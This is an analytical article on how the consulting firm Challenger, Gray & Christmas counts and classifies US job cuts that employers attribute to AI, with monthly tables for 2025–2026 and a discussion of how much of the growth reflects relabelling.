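# Job cuts attributed to AI in the Challenger, Gray &amp; Christmas reports, 2025–2026

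## What does Challenger, Gray & Christmas count?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm, counts the job cuts that employers in the United States announce each month and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. Employers cited artificial intelligence for 54,836 cuts announced in 2025, according to the firm's *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). They cited it for 142,393 from January to November 2026, according to *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), an account of the firm's latest report in the trade publication Human Resources Director. These numbers reflect what employers said about their own plans and are not a verified count of jobs that AI eliminated.

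An AI-attributed cut is an announced job cut that Challenger, Gray & Christmas files under "Artificial Intelligence", whether or not AI was the true cause. Such cuts made up about 5 percent of the 1,206,374 that employers announced in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, they made up about 21 percent of a much smaller total, which the firm's *Challenger Report* put at 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026).

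### The firm and its monthly report

Challenger's main business is outplacement, which is job-search help that employers pay for when they dismiss workers. According to Wikipedia's *Challenger, Gray & Christmas*, the founder, James Challenger, lost a job at a law firm in 1961 for taking time off. The experience left him interested in how people look for work and what companies owe the workers they dismiss. Motorola, McDonald's, United Airlines and Sears were among the firm's first big customers. By 1977, the firm was already one of the oldest and largest in the trade, and an estimated 40 percent of major American companies offered outplacement. Most large companies offer it now.

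The firm therefore sells to companies that are about to cut staff, and news stories that quote its layoff figures also put its name in front of those potential clients. For example, the web page for Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023) follows the month's figures with a contact for interviews, a long list of clippings from CNN, Fortune, the New York Post and others that used the data, and finally an invitation to get started with outplacement.

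That is a good reason to read the firm's headlines and quotations with some care. It is weaker evidence against the numbers, because the firm publicizes quiet months too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) reported the lowest monthly total in two years and quoted Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer and usual spokesman, as saying that "while AI is shifting the labor market, it is not dismantling it". The firm has also made an error that understated the increase in layoffs. In December 2025 it reported that the year's cuts so far were 54 percent higher than the year before, but it had compared eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024. NewsNation's *Layoff announcements top 1.1 million, most since 2020 pandemic* repeated the figure. A month later, Challenger, Gray & Christmas acknowledged that the correct figure was 62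 percent.

The report's tables go back to 1989, but the early figures look rough. The total for 1992 is marked with an asterisk and is exactly 500,000, and the third and fourth quarters of that year differ by a single job. Someone seems to have taken a round annual estimate and split what remained after the first two quarters evenly between the last two. This doesn't affect the AI figures, but statements such as the firm's description of 2025 as "the seventh-highest year since 1989" depend on those tables.

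Challenger publishes a new report early each month, usually on a Thursday and often one day before the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official jobs report. Financial markets follow it, and CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, summarizes each release in its coverage of economic data. Reporters use the totals as a gauge of layoffs. NewsNation noted that the report drew more attention in late 2025, when a federal government shutdown interrupted the official statistics. The Labor Department abandoned a full October jobs report and expected to publish November's more than ten days late, so the Federal Reserve had to decide on interest rates before the November figures arrived. Smith suggested at the time, in *November Challenger Report*, that Challenger's data and other private indicators could partly make up for the missing statistics. Challenger's data could not fully replace them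 because Challenger and the government count different things.

### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it plans to eliminate, whether or not anyone has yet lost a job. Suppose a company announces that it will eliminate 100 positions. Of these, 30 are vacant, 20 belong to people who accept early retirement, and 50 belong to people the company lays off. Over the same period, it hires 60 people in another division. Challenger counts 100 job cuts, but the company has laid off 50 people, and its employment has fallen by 10, since 70 people left and 60 arrived. Unemployment rises by fewer than 50 if some of the laid-off workers find new jobs at once, and it may not rise at all if the 60 new hires had been out of work.

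The real count includes everything in that example. Announced cuts can come from open or planned positions as well as current payrolls, and they can take effect at once or over weeks or months. Some never happen because circumstances change (CME Group, 2026). The count can also include withdrawn hiring plans (CME Group, 2025). The total does not separate dismissals from attrition, where an employer leaves a post empty after someone quits. Challenger, Gray & Christmas stated in a note to its 2025 totals that some of the reductions are workers who will take early retirement offers.

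Multi-year plans further distort the monthly figures. When an employer announces a range, or a reduction spread over years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas records "the announced figure". Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. For that month, Blumenfeld reported 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, the sector's highest total since at least 2012. She also reported 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The firm appears to have counted most of a plan that runs to 2030 in a single month, and most of those jobs probably still exist. P&G named AI among its reasons, so this matters for the AI count too.

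News stories often report planned job cuts as cuts that have already happened. Fortune ran Burleigh's *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs* (2026) under a headline stating that 1.2 million jobs "were actually slashed" in 2025. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story taken from The Hill, reports that employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in November 2026, although this number, like Fortune's, is a total of planned cuts.

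Plans and outcomes can diverge in the short run, as they did that same week. Announced cuts had jumped 71 percent from October to November, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. Both figures can be right because someone whose job will end next spring, or in 2029, has no claim to file yet, and someone who retires early may never file one.

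### Where the numbers come from

Descriptions of the firm's sources differ. CME Group describes the report as a count based on mass-layoff data from state labor departments, and goes on to call it "basically a rehash" of the weekly jobless claims. The second description is hard to square with November 2026, when the two series moved in opposite directions. The first is at best incomplete, because the firm's own account of two cases from July 2026 shows it working from other material. For a 7 percent reduction at the payments company Visa, Challenger, Gray & Christmas relied on what the company had said. For 12 nursing positions at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, it consulted a press release from the nurses' union, an article on the news site Gothamist that carried the hospital's reply, and the website of the software vendor involved. (Which reason the firm then assigned to each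 is a separate matter.)

Companies also disclose cuts in regulatory filings. In June 2023, for example, the education technology company Chegg said in a filing that it was cutting 4 percent of its workforce, about 80 people, according to Thorbecke's CNN article *AI is already linked to layoffs in the industry that created it*.

State labor departments receive WARN notices, named for the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, a federal law that generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff or the closing of a site. Some states have similar laws. A notice is far more concrete than a press release about the next four years. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) used the notices to list cuts by place and date. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream, for instance, had given notice of 1,095 layoffs in Bakersfield and 448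 in Tulare, California, effective December 19, and 803 in Laurel, Maryland, effective the next day. But a WARN notice is only a statement of intent. According to *What we do*, a page on the notice database WARNAct.io, the final number of workers may be higher or lower than the number in the filing, and employers sometimes amend or rescind a notice.

No law requires employers to tell Challenger about job cuts, so the count depends on what becomes public and what the firm finds. CME Group warns that the report leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer time. Challenger counted a cut of a dozen jobs at Montefiore, but a union had publicized it. A company that lets four people go each month without announcing it will probably never appear in the report.

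The firm also chooses which job cuts to include. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk, was dismissing federal workers en masse. Over two months, the firm tracked 280,253 planned layoffs of federal workers and contractors at 27 agencies. According to Reuters' *US announced job cuts surge in March on Doge hit*, it did not include the tens of thousands of probationary workers, mostly people new to their posts, whom DOGE had fired. Courts ordered the government to reinstate about 24,000 workers, and the firm left those out of its March hiring figures too. It acknowledged that its total might have included some probationary workers as part of individual agencies' layoff plans. The total therefore included plans that had yet to take effect but left out many dismissals that had already happened. Excluding the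 firings may have been defensible, since so many were being challenged in court, but it means that the actual number of layoffs could be higher or lower than the total.

### How AI became a separate reason

The firm had published tables of reasons for job cuts for years before AI first appeared in one, in the report for May 2023, released on June 1. Bloomberg Law's *Job Cuts From AI Are Just Beginning, Challenger Report Suggests* (2023) reported the addition the same day. The table attributed 3,900 cuts to AI, about 5 percent of that month's 80,089, which made AI the seventh most common reason in Snider's (2023) ranking. Andy Challenger told Shin (2023), in *The A.I. job culling has already begun*, that all 3,900 were in the technology industry. The report did not name the companies.

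The firm probably added the new line because employers had started to give AI as a reason for job cuts. Challenger told Shin that the firm expected AI to lead to job losses but was "surprised how quickly the technology was cited as a reason". OpenAI had released ChatGPT half a year earlier, and that spring several organizations publicly tied staffing decisions to AI. Gizmodo's *Nearly 4,000 Jobs Were Lost to AI Last Month, Report Shows* mentioned two of them. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had said that the company would slow or pause hiring for roles that AI could fill in back-office departments, which had around 26,000 positions. The National Eating Disorder Association had replaced its telephone helpline with a chatbot named Tessa, but soon withdrew the chatbot because it might have given harmful information to people seeking help.

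The helpline's job cuts cannot be among the 3,900, because the association is not a technology company. IBM's withdrawn hiring plans could be, since such plans can count as cuts, but Challenger has not published enough to tell whether they were included.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas had no separate category for cuts that employers blamed on AI until May 2023, so the series does not show how many there were before then. From then through November 2026 the firm recorded 214,218 such cuts, according to Human Resources Director. Only 16,989 of those date from 2023 and 2024. At the start, Challenger told Shin that he did not know whether companies would keep naming AI as a reason, because it was unclear how investors would react.

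## How does a job cut come to be recorded under AI?

In July 2026 the payments company Visa announced that it would cut its workforce by 7 percent. It attributed the cuts to a drive for efficiency in which AI would reshape work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas filed them under "Artificial Intelligence", and its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) treated the case as straightforward.

Once Challenger has found an announcement, it needs to determine how many jobs are being cut. Challenger published only the percentage for Visa, so readers cannot tell how many jobs it counted or whether it included jobs outside the United States.

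The firm also records a month, an industry, a location and a reason for each entry. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) explains that the firm uses the employer's headquarters as the location unless the announcement specifies where the layoffs will take place. Under this convention, the firm recorded 289,586 cuts in Washington, D.C. in the first half of 2025, although many of the federal jobs were in other cities. The tables by industry, by state and by reason divide up the same set of jobs, so each adds up to the same monthly total, which was 33,429 in July 2026. "Artificial Intelligence" was the recorded reason for 10,970 of those cuts, including Visa's.

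### One reason for each job

Challenger counts each job cut under only one reason. Blumenfeld's table for 2025 has 28 rows, from "DOGE Actions" with 293,753 cuts to "Relocation (International)" with 20, and they add up to 1,206,374, the total number of cuts employers announced that year. If the firm had entered a cut under every reason the employer mentioned, the rows would add up to more than the total. The 25 rows for January to July 2026 also add up to that period's total, 477,033.

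The firm's reports do not explain how it classifies an announcement that gives more than one reason for job cuts. If a company announced 1,000 cuts, 600 from closing a warehouse and 400 from automating customer service, Challenger could split them between "Closing" and "Artificial Intelligence", or it could put all 1,000 under whichever reason seemed more important. The table would add up either way, so its totals do not show which method the firm uses.

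Challenger, Gray & Christmas's wording is sometimes less precise than its tables. In its July 2026 report, the firm stated that employers had cited AI in "112,713 job cut announcements", but that figure is the number of jobs. The number of announcements must be far smaller, and the firm doesn't give it. Blumenfeld described AI as "responsible for" the 54,836 cuts of 2025, which presents the employers' stated reason as the cause.

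In its June 2025 report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas mistakenly described the cuts attributed to AI as part of those attributed to technological updates. It wrote that technological updates had led to 20,000 cuts so far that year and that "of these, 75" were explicitly due to AI. But the table lists the 75 in a separate row, and the total of 744,308 is correct only if they are added to the 20,000. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, repeated the error. A month later, the firm's *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) correctly reported 20,219 cuts from technological updates and "another 10,375" from AI.

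### When an employer gives several reasons

Suppose a retailer cuts 1,000 jobs at its head office and cites weak sales, a recent merger and new AI tools. If Challenger files all the cuts under AI, the AI count includes 1,000 jobs for which AI was one of three factors, and perhaps the least important. If Challenger files them under "Market/Economic Conditions", the AI count leaves out 1,000 jobs for which the employer cited AI. The AI total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of cuts that employers connected with AI. Measuring how much the two errors offset each other would require a list of secondary reasons, which Challenger doesn't publish.

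Overlaps like this are probably common, because the categories mix events outside the company ("Tariffs", "Natural Disaster"), ways of making a cut ("Closing", "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts") and motives for making one ("Cost-Cutting"). A bank that closes a processing center to save money, because software now does the work, would fit at least three rows. The list also changes as new reasons arise. It had 23 rows in June 2025 and 28 by the end of the year, and the 2026 list includes "Avian Flu" and "Legal Trouble".

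An employer can mention AI when explaining layoffs without Challenger counting them under AI. In 2024, UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's 116-year history. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers. Constantz (2024) reported both statements in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, along with Challenger's total of a little over 4,600 AI-attributed cuts since May 2023. Technology companies had accounted for 3,900 of those in the first month. That leaves only about 700 for all the months since, so Challenger must have filed most or all of the UPS layoffs under another reason.

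According to Constantz, the AI category included jobs whose tasks AI had taken over, but also jobs that companies cut to free up money for hiring people with AI experience. Dropbox, the file-storage company, had let people go to make room for new staff with AI skills. Chegg, the education company, and Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, had cut staff after AI products undercut their businesses. In those two cases, AI competed with what the company sold rather than doing the dismissed employees' work.

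The category seems to have stayed this broad. In the report for June 2026, Blumenfeld quoted Andy Challenger as saying that technology companies were "restructuring around it, automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". Of these, only "automating roles" clearly means that AI takes over a worker's tasks. Visa's statement was about how AI would change work in the future. Challenger publishes one number for all of these, so a reader cannot separate jobs that AI already does from jobs an employer cut to pay for AI.

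### The categories next to AI

Five other categories could contain cuts that involved AI. The table below gives their totals from Blumenfeld's report for 2025 and from the July 2026 report by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, with each category's share of all announced cuts.

| Stated reason | 2025 | January–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 (4.5%) | 112,713 (23.6%) |
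| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 (1.7%) | 12 (under 0.1%) |
| Technological Update (automation) | no such row | 1,353 (0.3%) |
| Restructuring | 133,611 (11.1%) | 57,476 (12.0%) |
| Cost-Cutting | 81,392 (6.7%) | 34,702 (7.3%) |
| No Reason Provided | 21,918 (1.8%) | 1,837 (0.4%) |
| All announced cuts | 1,206,374 | 477,033 |

The July 2026 report defines only one of these categories, "Technological Update (possibly AI)." Challenger, Gray & Christmas uses it when a company mainly blames new technology for its layoffs and hints at AI without directly linking AI to the cuts. In mid-2025, Andy Challenger told CFO Dive that companies were using the term "technological update" more than they had over the previous decade, and that he suspected some AI job cuts were being counted in that category.

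The total for this category stood at exactly 20,000 in June 2025. Such a round number suggests one very large announcement, or perhaps a few, but the firm did not say whose. It added 219 in July and nothing for the rest of the year. (Whether later cuts of the same kind went under AI instead matters a great deal for how one reads the growth of the AI count.)

The category "Technological Update (automation)" is new in 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas hasn't defined it, but the name suggests machinery or software rather than AI. In its report for July 2025, the firm described technological updates as including both automation and the adoption of AI, so the 20,219 "possibly AI" cuts for 2025 may include some that would now go in the automation row. Adding them to the AI total for 2025 gives a more generous estimate of 75,055 cuts, 37 percent more than the AI row alone, but some of the extra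 cuts may have had nothing to do with AI. For the first seven months of 2026, including the "possibly AI" row adds 12 cuts to the AI total.

"Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting" are much larger categories and are harder to separate from AI. In October 2025 employers attributed 50,437 cuts to cost-cutting, the leading reason that month, with AI second, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). More than 60 percent of the cost-cutting total for the year came from that month. Almost any large cut saves money and rearranges a company, so whether it is recorded under one of these headings or under AI probably depends on what the employer chose to emphasize. If Visa had described its efficiency drive without mentioning AI, the cuts could reasonably have been recorded under "Cost-Cutting".

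Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a plan "looks a lot like plain cost cutting" if it doesn't specify the work it redesigns or the skills it builds. Challenger could apply this stricter test before recording a cut under AI, but nothing in its account of the Visa decision suggests that it does.

"No Reason Provided" covers cuts that employers did not explain. If an employer replaced workers with AI and gave no reason, the cuts would belong here, if Challenger found them at all. The category has shrunk from 1.8 percent of announced cuts to 0.4 percent. Employers may be giving reasons more often, or Challenger may be finding reasons for cuts it would once have left unexplained.

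### Visa and Montefiore

Challenger, Gray & Christmas compared the Visa decision with a harder case to illustrate the "ambiguous nature" of AI-attributed cuts. Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system, had eliminated 12 utilization review nurse positions after adopting software from Datavant. These nurses check whether a patient's care is medically necessary and meets insurers' requirements.

The New York State Nurses Association, the nurses' union, filed a grievance and announced that the hospital was replacing workers with AI. The union's new contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders if it were doing so. Hospital leaders called the union's description misleading. Challenger's researchers saw that Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger recorded the cuts as "Technological Update (possibly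 AI)". Those 12 nursing positions are the only cuts in that category for the first seven months of 2026.

Challenger counted Visa's cuts under AI but not Montefiore's, mostly because of what the employers said. Visa connected its cuts with AI, though Challenger's account mentions no evidence that an AI system was already doing the departing employees' work. Montefiore had brought in the software and cut the positions, but it disputed that the two were connected. If the union is right, Montefiore is a clearer example of AI replacing workers than Visa is.

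The Montefiore cuts may not meet the firm's definition of "possibly AI" either. That category is for companies that give new technology as the main reason for layoffs, but in Challenger's account the union makes this connection, not the hospital. If the firm had relied only on the hospital's words, it might have chosen another category. It seems to have given some weight to the union's statement and the vendor's website. This is a sensible way to handle a dispute, but it means that the table of reasons partly reflects Challenger's judgment as well as what employers said.

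Recording the twelve nurses' jobs under AI would barely have changed the national total, but it would have raised the health care total for AI from 39 to 51. Challenger had recorded only one AI-attributed cut in health care since the category began, 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider in October 2025. Andy Challenger said that if the software does run on AI, Montefiore is an example of AI reshaping a workplace and putting people out of work.

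### Ranges and plans that run for years

When a company announces a range or a multi-year plan, Challenger records the announced figure. Suppose a company announces in March 2026 that AI will allow it to eliminate 3,600 jobs over three years. Challenger counts all 3,600 in March and none over the next 35 months, even if the company cuts a steady 100 jobs a month. The monthly count therefore jumps when the company announces its plan and drops back before most of the layoffs have happened.

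This would even out over time if employers announced about the same number of cuts every year, but it doesn't while announcements are growing. For example, employers might announce 3,000 cuts in the first year, 6,000 in the second and 9,000 in the third, and carry out each plan evenly over three years, starting in the year they announce it. Challenger would count 9,000 cuts in the third year, but employers would eliminate 6,000 jobs that year: 1,000 from the first plan, 2,000 from the second and 3,000 from the third.

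This problem probably affects the AI count more than most of the others, because the AI count has been growing and many of the plans behind it are long-term. Inland News Today quoted Andy Challenger as saying that the consumer products makers and insurers that cited AI in November 2026 were tying it to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Readers can't correct the monthly figures themselves, because the report does not separate short-term layoffs from long-term ones (CME Group, 2026). The figures are also not seasonally adjusted, so a jump from one month to the next may partly reflect the time of year.

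When a company announces a range, it is unclear which number counts as "the announced figure". Under a plan like Procter & Gamble's, to shrink part of its workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, the upper end gives a count 50 percent larger than the lower end. Challenger would also need to know how many people work in that part of the company.

Companies can also announce cuts under a long plan more than once. Procter & Gamble was one of two companies that led the consumer products cuts in August 2026, according to CME Group (2026), three months before it announced the plan to 2030. The two announcements may well concern different jobs. If they overlap, Challenger would have to subtract the jobs already counted, and it does not explain in its reports how it checks for this.

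It is also unclear when the firm began using this rule. The note about ranges and multi-year plans appears under the summary table in the July 2026 report. In the June 2025 and full-year 2025 reports, the note there covers early retirement and other voluntary departures. The firm may have adopted the rule in 2026 or only written down what it had always done. If it used to spread the cuts in a multi-year plan across those years, or count only the first year's cuts, the change in method accounts for part of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 totals.

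### What the firm does not publish

Researchers who sort documents into categories usually write a coding manual, which sets out what belongs in each category and how to handle borderline cases. They often have a second person code some of the documents independently, and they report how often the two agree. We found no coding manual or second-coder check for Challenger's table of reasons. We also looked for a company-level list of the cuts in each category and a policy on revising old figures, and found neither.

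The most important omission is a list of employers with the number of job cuts attributed to AI at each. Challenger names some employers in its reports, but it gave no number of jobs for Visa, and Blumenfeld gave none for Procter & Gamble in the report for November 2026. With a full list, an outsider could apply a different rule, such as counting only jobs whose tasks AI already performs, and see how much of the total remained.

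A second coder would matter because a few decisions can change the headline. Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in its July 2026 report that AI had been the leading reason for job cuts for five months in a row. That month, the firm attributed 10,970 cuts to AI and 7,960 to "Market/Economic Conditions". If it had moved 1,506 cuts from AI to market conditions, AI would have lost its lead. Reclassifying a 7 percent cut at one company with 22,000 employees would have been enough.

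The published figures suggest that the firm rarely revises its counts. The monthly totals for January to June 2025 are the same in the July 2026 report as they were in June 2025. The AI figures show no sign of revision either, since the 71,825 cuts it had recorded by the end of 2025 and the 112,713 from the next seven months add to the 184,538 it reported in August 2026.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas probably keeps a cut in its count even if the employer never carries it out. Its report for June 2025 put "DOGE Actions" at 286,679 and described many of the federal cuts as being in "legal limbo". If the firm removed plans that employers later dropped, one would expect some reductions, but the category finished the year at 293,753. It's also possible that every one of those plans survived.

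## How fast has the AI count grown, and how much of the growth is relabelling?

The number of AI-attributed cuts tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, it was 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. Part of this growth is probably relabelling, either because employers now blame AI for cuts they would once have explained differently or because Challenger now files cuts under AI that it would once have put in another category. Relabelling accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise, according to a rough calculation from the firm's tables, but the tables are also consistent with a much larger share.

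| Year | AI-attributed cuts | Multiple of the previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (May to December) | 4,247 | n/a |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.3 |
| 2026 (January to November) | 142,393 | 2.6 |

The 2023 figure of 4,247 is Challenger, Gray & Christmas's running total at the end of 2025 (71,825) minus its counts for 2024 and 2025.

The 2025 count is about 13 times the 2023 count, but multiples based on 2023 deserve little weight. Challenger had an AI category only from May of that year, and 3,900 of the year's 4,247 cuts came in that month. The average monthly count in 2025 was closer to nine times the average for May to December 2023. It was more than 90 times the average for June to December 2023, when employers cited AI for only about 50 cuts a month.

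### The monthly figures

| Month | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June 2025 | 75 | 744,308 | 0.01% |
| July 2025 | 10,300 | 62,075 | 16.6% |
| August 2025 | 0 | 85,979 | 0% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
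| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7.0% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 9.7% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25.3% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 25.8% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 30.6% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 32.8% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9.2% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
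| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

Most of the AI figures come from the firm's monthly reports or from summaries of them, such as Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts at 3-Month High* for March 2026. The others are calculated from year-to-date totals. The 2025 count rose from 75 at the end of June to 10,375 at the end of July, so July's count was 10,300. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) gave 7,000 for September and 17,375 for the year to date, which leaves none for August. The count then rose from 48,414 at the end of October (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million*, 2025) to 54,694 at the end of November (Human Resources Director), so November's count was 6,280.

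Only the September count is missing for 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) gave 3,462 AI cuts for August and 116,175 for the year to date. Subtracting that total and the counts for October and November from 142,393 leaves 3,961 for September. 李's *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, a Chinese news story on the September report, put AI's share of the year's cuts at about 21 percent. The derived figure gives 21.0 percent, but this is a loose check, because a September count a thousand or so higher or lower would change the share by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

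The 31,039 cuts are from October 2025, although the firm published the number that November. The figure for October 2026 is 1,265.

### Why one month's change is weak evidence

October 2025 accounted for 57 percent of that year's AI cuts, and July and October together accounted for 75 percent. Eight of the twelve months (January to June, August and December) had 217 AI cuts combined. The record month, May 2026, accounted for 27 percent of the 2026 total so far. The monthly count fell by more than 90 percent between May and August and was lower still in October, before it jumped to 20,992.

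The count swings this much because a few large announcements can dominate a month. Challenger tracked nearly 450 job cut plans in October 2025, up from just under 400 in September. The number of plans rose by roughly an eighth, but the number of job cuts rose by 183 percent. The firm doesn't say how many of those plans cited AI. Still, several of its monthly AI counts are round numbers, including 3,900 in May 2023, 10,300 in July 2025 and 7,000 in September 2025. These look more like one or two companies' announcements than the sum of dozens.

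Random timing alone can produce large swings in the monthly count. Suppose that companies announce large AI cuts independently of one another, at a constant average rate of two announcements a month, and that each announcement covers 5,000 jobs. The long-run average is 10,000 cuts a month, but under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, about one month in seven would have no AI cuts and about one in seven would have 20,000 or more. A reader who saw an empty month followed by one with 20,000 cuts could easily mistake the increase for the start of a wave. Real announcements vary in size and tend to cluster around earnings reports and budget seasons, which makes the swings larger.

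The measured growth therefore depends heavily on the comparison month. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in a headline that AI layoffs had surged 16-fold in November (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). That is correct relative to October, but November's AI cuts were 46 percent lower than May's and more than triple those of November 2025. October's AI cuts were down 96 percent from the previous October.

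Streaks of a few months can also mislead. JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026) described the trend as accelerating after AI had been the leading reason for cuts in March and April. The record in May seemed to support this, but in August AI fell to fourth place, behind restructuring, market conditions and closings.

Comparing longer periods smooths out some of the noise and reveals a decline that the annual totals don't show. From July to November 2026, employers cited AI for 40,650 cuts, 26 percent fewer than the 54,619 in the same months of 2025. All of the growth over 2025 came in the first half of 2026, and the first half of 2025 had only 75 AI cuts.

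The growth is still real, at least as a count of cuts that employers attributed to AI. Every month of 2026 had more than 1,200 AI cuts, and the median month had 10,970. In 2025 the median month had no more than 75. But the series looks more like a surge than a steady climb, with 71 percent of the year's AI cuts coming from March to July 2026. Three quiet months followed, then a large one in November. It is too early to tell whether that began another surge.

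### AI's share of all announced cuts

AI accounted for 4.5 percent of all job cuts employers announced in 2025, or 6.0 percent excluding the DOGE cuts, which have little to do with how private companies use AI.

In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 20.6 percent of announced job cuts to AI, up from 4.7 percent in the same months of 2025. The number of AI cuts grew 2.6-fold, but their share grew more than fourfold because total cuts fell by 41 percent. If the total had not fallen, the 142,393 AI cuts would have made up 12 percent of it.

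The end of the DOGE cuts accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in the total. Without those cuts in the 2025 figures, the total fell by 21 percent, and AI's share rose from 6.2 percent to 20.6 percent. Challenger, Gray & Christmas made a similar adjustment in its August 2026 report, which found that total cuts for the year so far were down 41 percent, but only 15 percent excluding the government sector. Comparisons that leave out the DOGE cuts are more useful for judging the growth in AI's share, because those cuts made the share unusually small in 2025.

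Monthly figures have the same problem. The number of AI cuts fell by almost half between April and July 2026, but AI's share of all cuts rose from 26 percent to 33 percent because cuts for other reasons fell even faster. Someone who followed only the share would have concluded that AI layoffs were increasing.

AI's place at the top of the ranking for 2026 is also less secure. At the end of August it led "Market/Economic Conditions" by 10,840 cuts. Market conditions then became the leading reason for three months in a row, with 25,107 cuts in November alone, as Human Resources Director reported. Market conditions has probably overtaken AI for the year, since it needed only 11,951 of the 87,275 cuts that employers announced in September and October, and it was the top reason in both months.

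### Errors in press reports

JBizNews reported 88,387 total cuts for April 2026, but Challenger's figure is 83,387. The article gave AI's share as 26 percent, which fits only the correct total, since AI's 21,490 cuts would be 24 percent of the wrong one. With the wrong total, the increase from March would also be 46 percent instead of 38 percent. CME Group's summary gives 397,755 cuts through May, which adds up only if April had 83,387.

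CME Group printed the AI count for October 2025 as 31,309 instead of 31,039, swapping two digits. The error changes AI's share of that month's job cuts by less than 0.2 percentage points, but monthly figures that include it don't add up to the annual total.

Misleading descriptions do more harm than wrong numbers. CBS News' *AI is leading to thousands of job losses, report finds* (2025) stated that companies' growing use of generative AI "accounted for" more than 10,000 cuts in the first seven months of 2025. This presents a stated reason as a cause and suggests the cuts were spread over seven months, when all but 75 came in July.

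### Cuts that might once have been technological updates

The most obvious source of relabelled cuts is the category "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which covers cuts where employers only hint at AI. Challenger's July 2025 report, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that this category and the AI category together "suggest[ed] a significant acceleration in AI-related restructuring", although cuts attributed to technological updates had grown by only 219 that month.

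If cuts had merely moved from the technological-update category to the AI category, the AI count would rise but the combined total would not. The table below compares the same months of 2025 and 2026. The combined figures for 2026 include both technological-update rows because the single row for 2025 may have covered both kinds.

| Months compared | AI alone, 2025 to 2026 | Multiple | AI plus technological updates, 2025 to 2026 | Multiple |
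| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–June | 75 to 101,743 | 1,357 | 20,075 to 103,096 | 5.1 |
| January–July | 10,375 to 112,713 | 10.9 | 30,594 to 114,078 | 3.7 |
| January–November | 54,694 to 142,393 | 2.6 | 74,913 to about 143,800 | 1.9 |

(The last combined figure assumes that Challenger recorded no technological updates after August 2026. A few thousand more would barely change it.)

For January to July, the AI count rose about 11-fold, while the combined count rose about 3.7-fold. The 11-fold increase therefore overstates how much more often employers blamed this general kind of technology. Moving cuts between these categories cannot explain the 3.7-fold increase, which is still large.

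Changes in the number of jobs are helpful here because multiples are very sensitive to a small starting figure. Between the two seven-month periods, cuts attributed to AI rose by 102,338, while cuts attributed to technological updates fell by 18,854. If that entire fall came from relabelling cuts as AI, relabelling would explain 18 percent of AI's rise.

This estimate assumes that, without relabelling, employers would have attributed as many cuts to technological updates in 2026 as in 2025, but they might have attributed many more. From January to July 2025, AI accounted for about a third of the cuts under the two labels and technological updates for two-thirds. If that split had held in 2026, the AI count would have been about 38,700 instead of 112,713, and relabelling would explain 72 percent of the rise.

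The lower estimate seems much more plausible. The 2025 split depends on the 20,000 cuts attributed to technological updates by June. These probably came from only a few announcements, too few to show how employers in general would have described their cuts a year later. The timing also suggests that relabelling played a limited role. The technological update category was nearly empty in the second half of 2025, so it had almost no cuts left to relabel as AI. Yet from that half-year to the first half of 2026, the AI count grew by another 86 percent, and AI and technological updates together grew by 88 percent.

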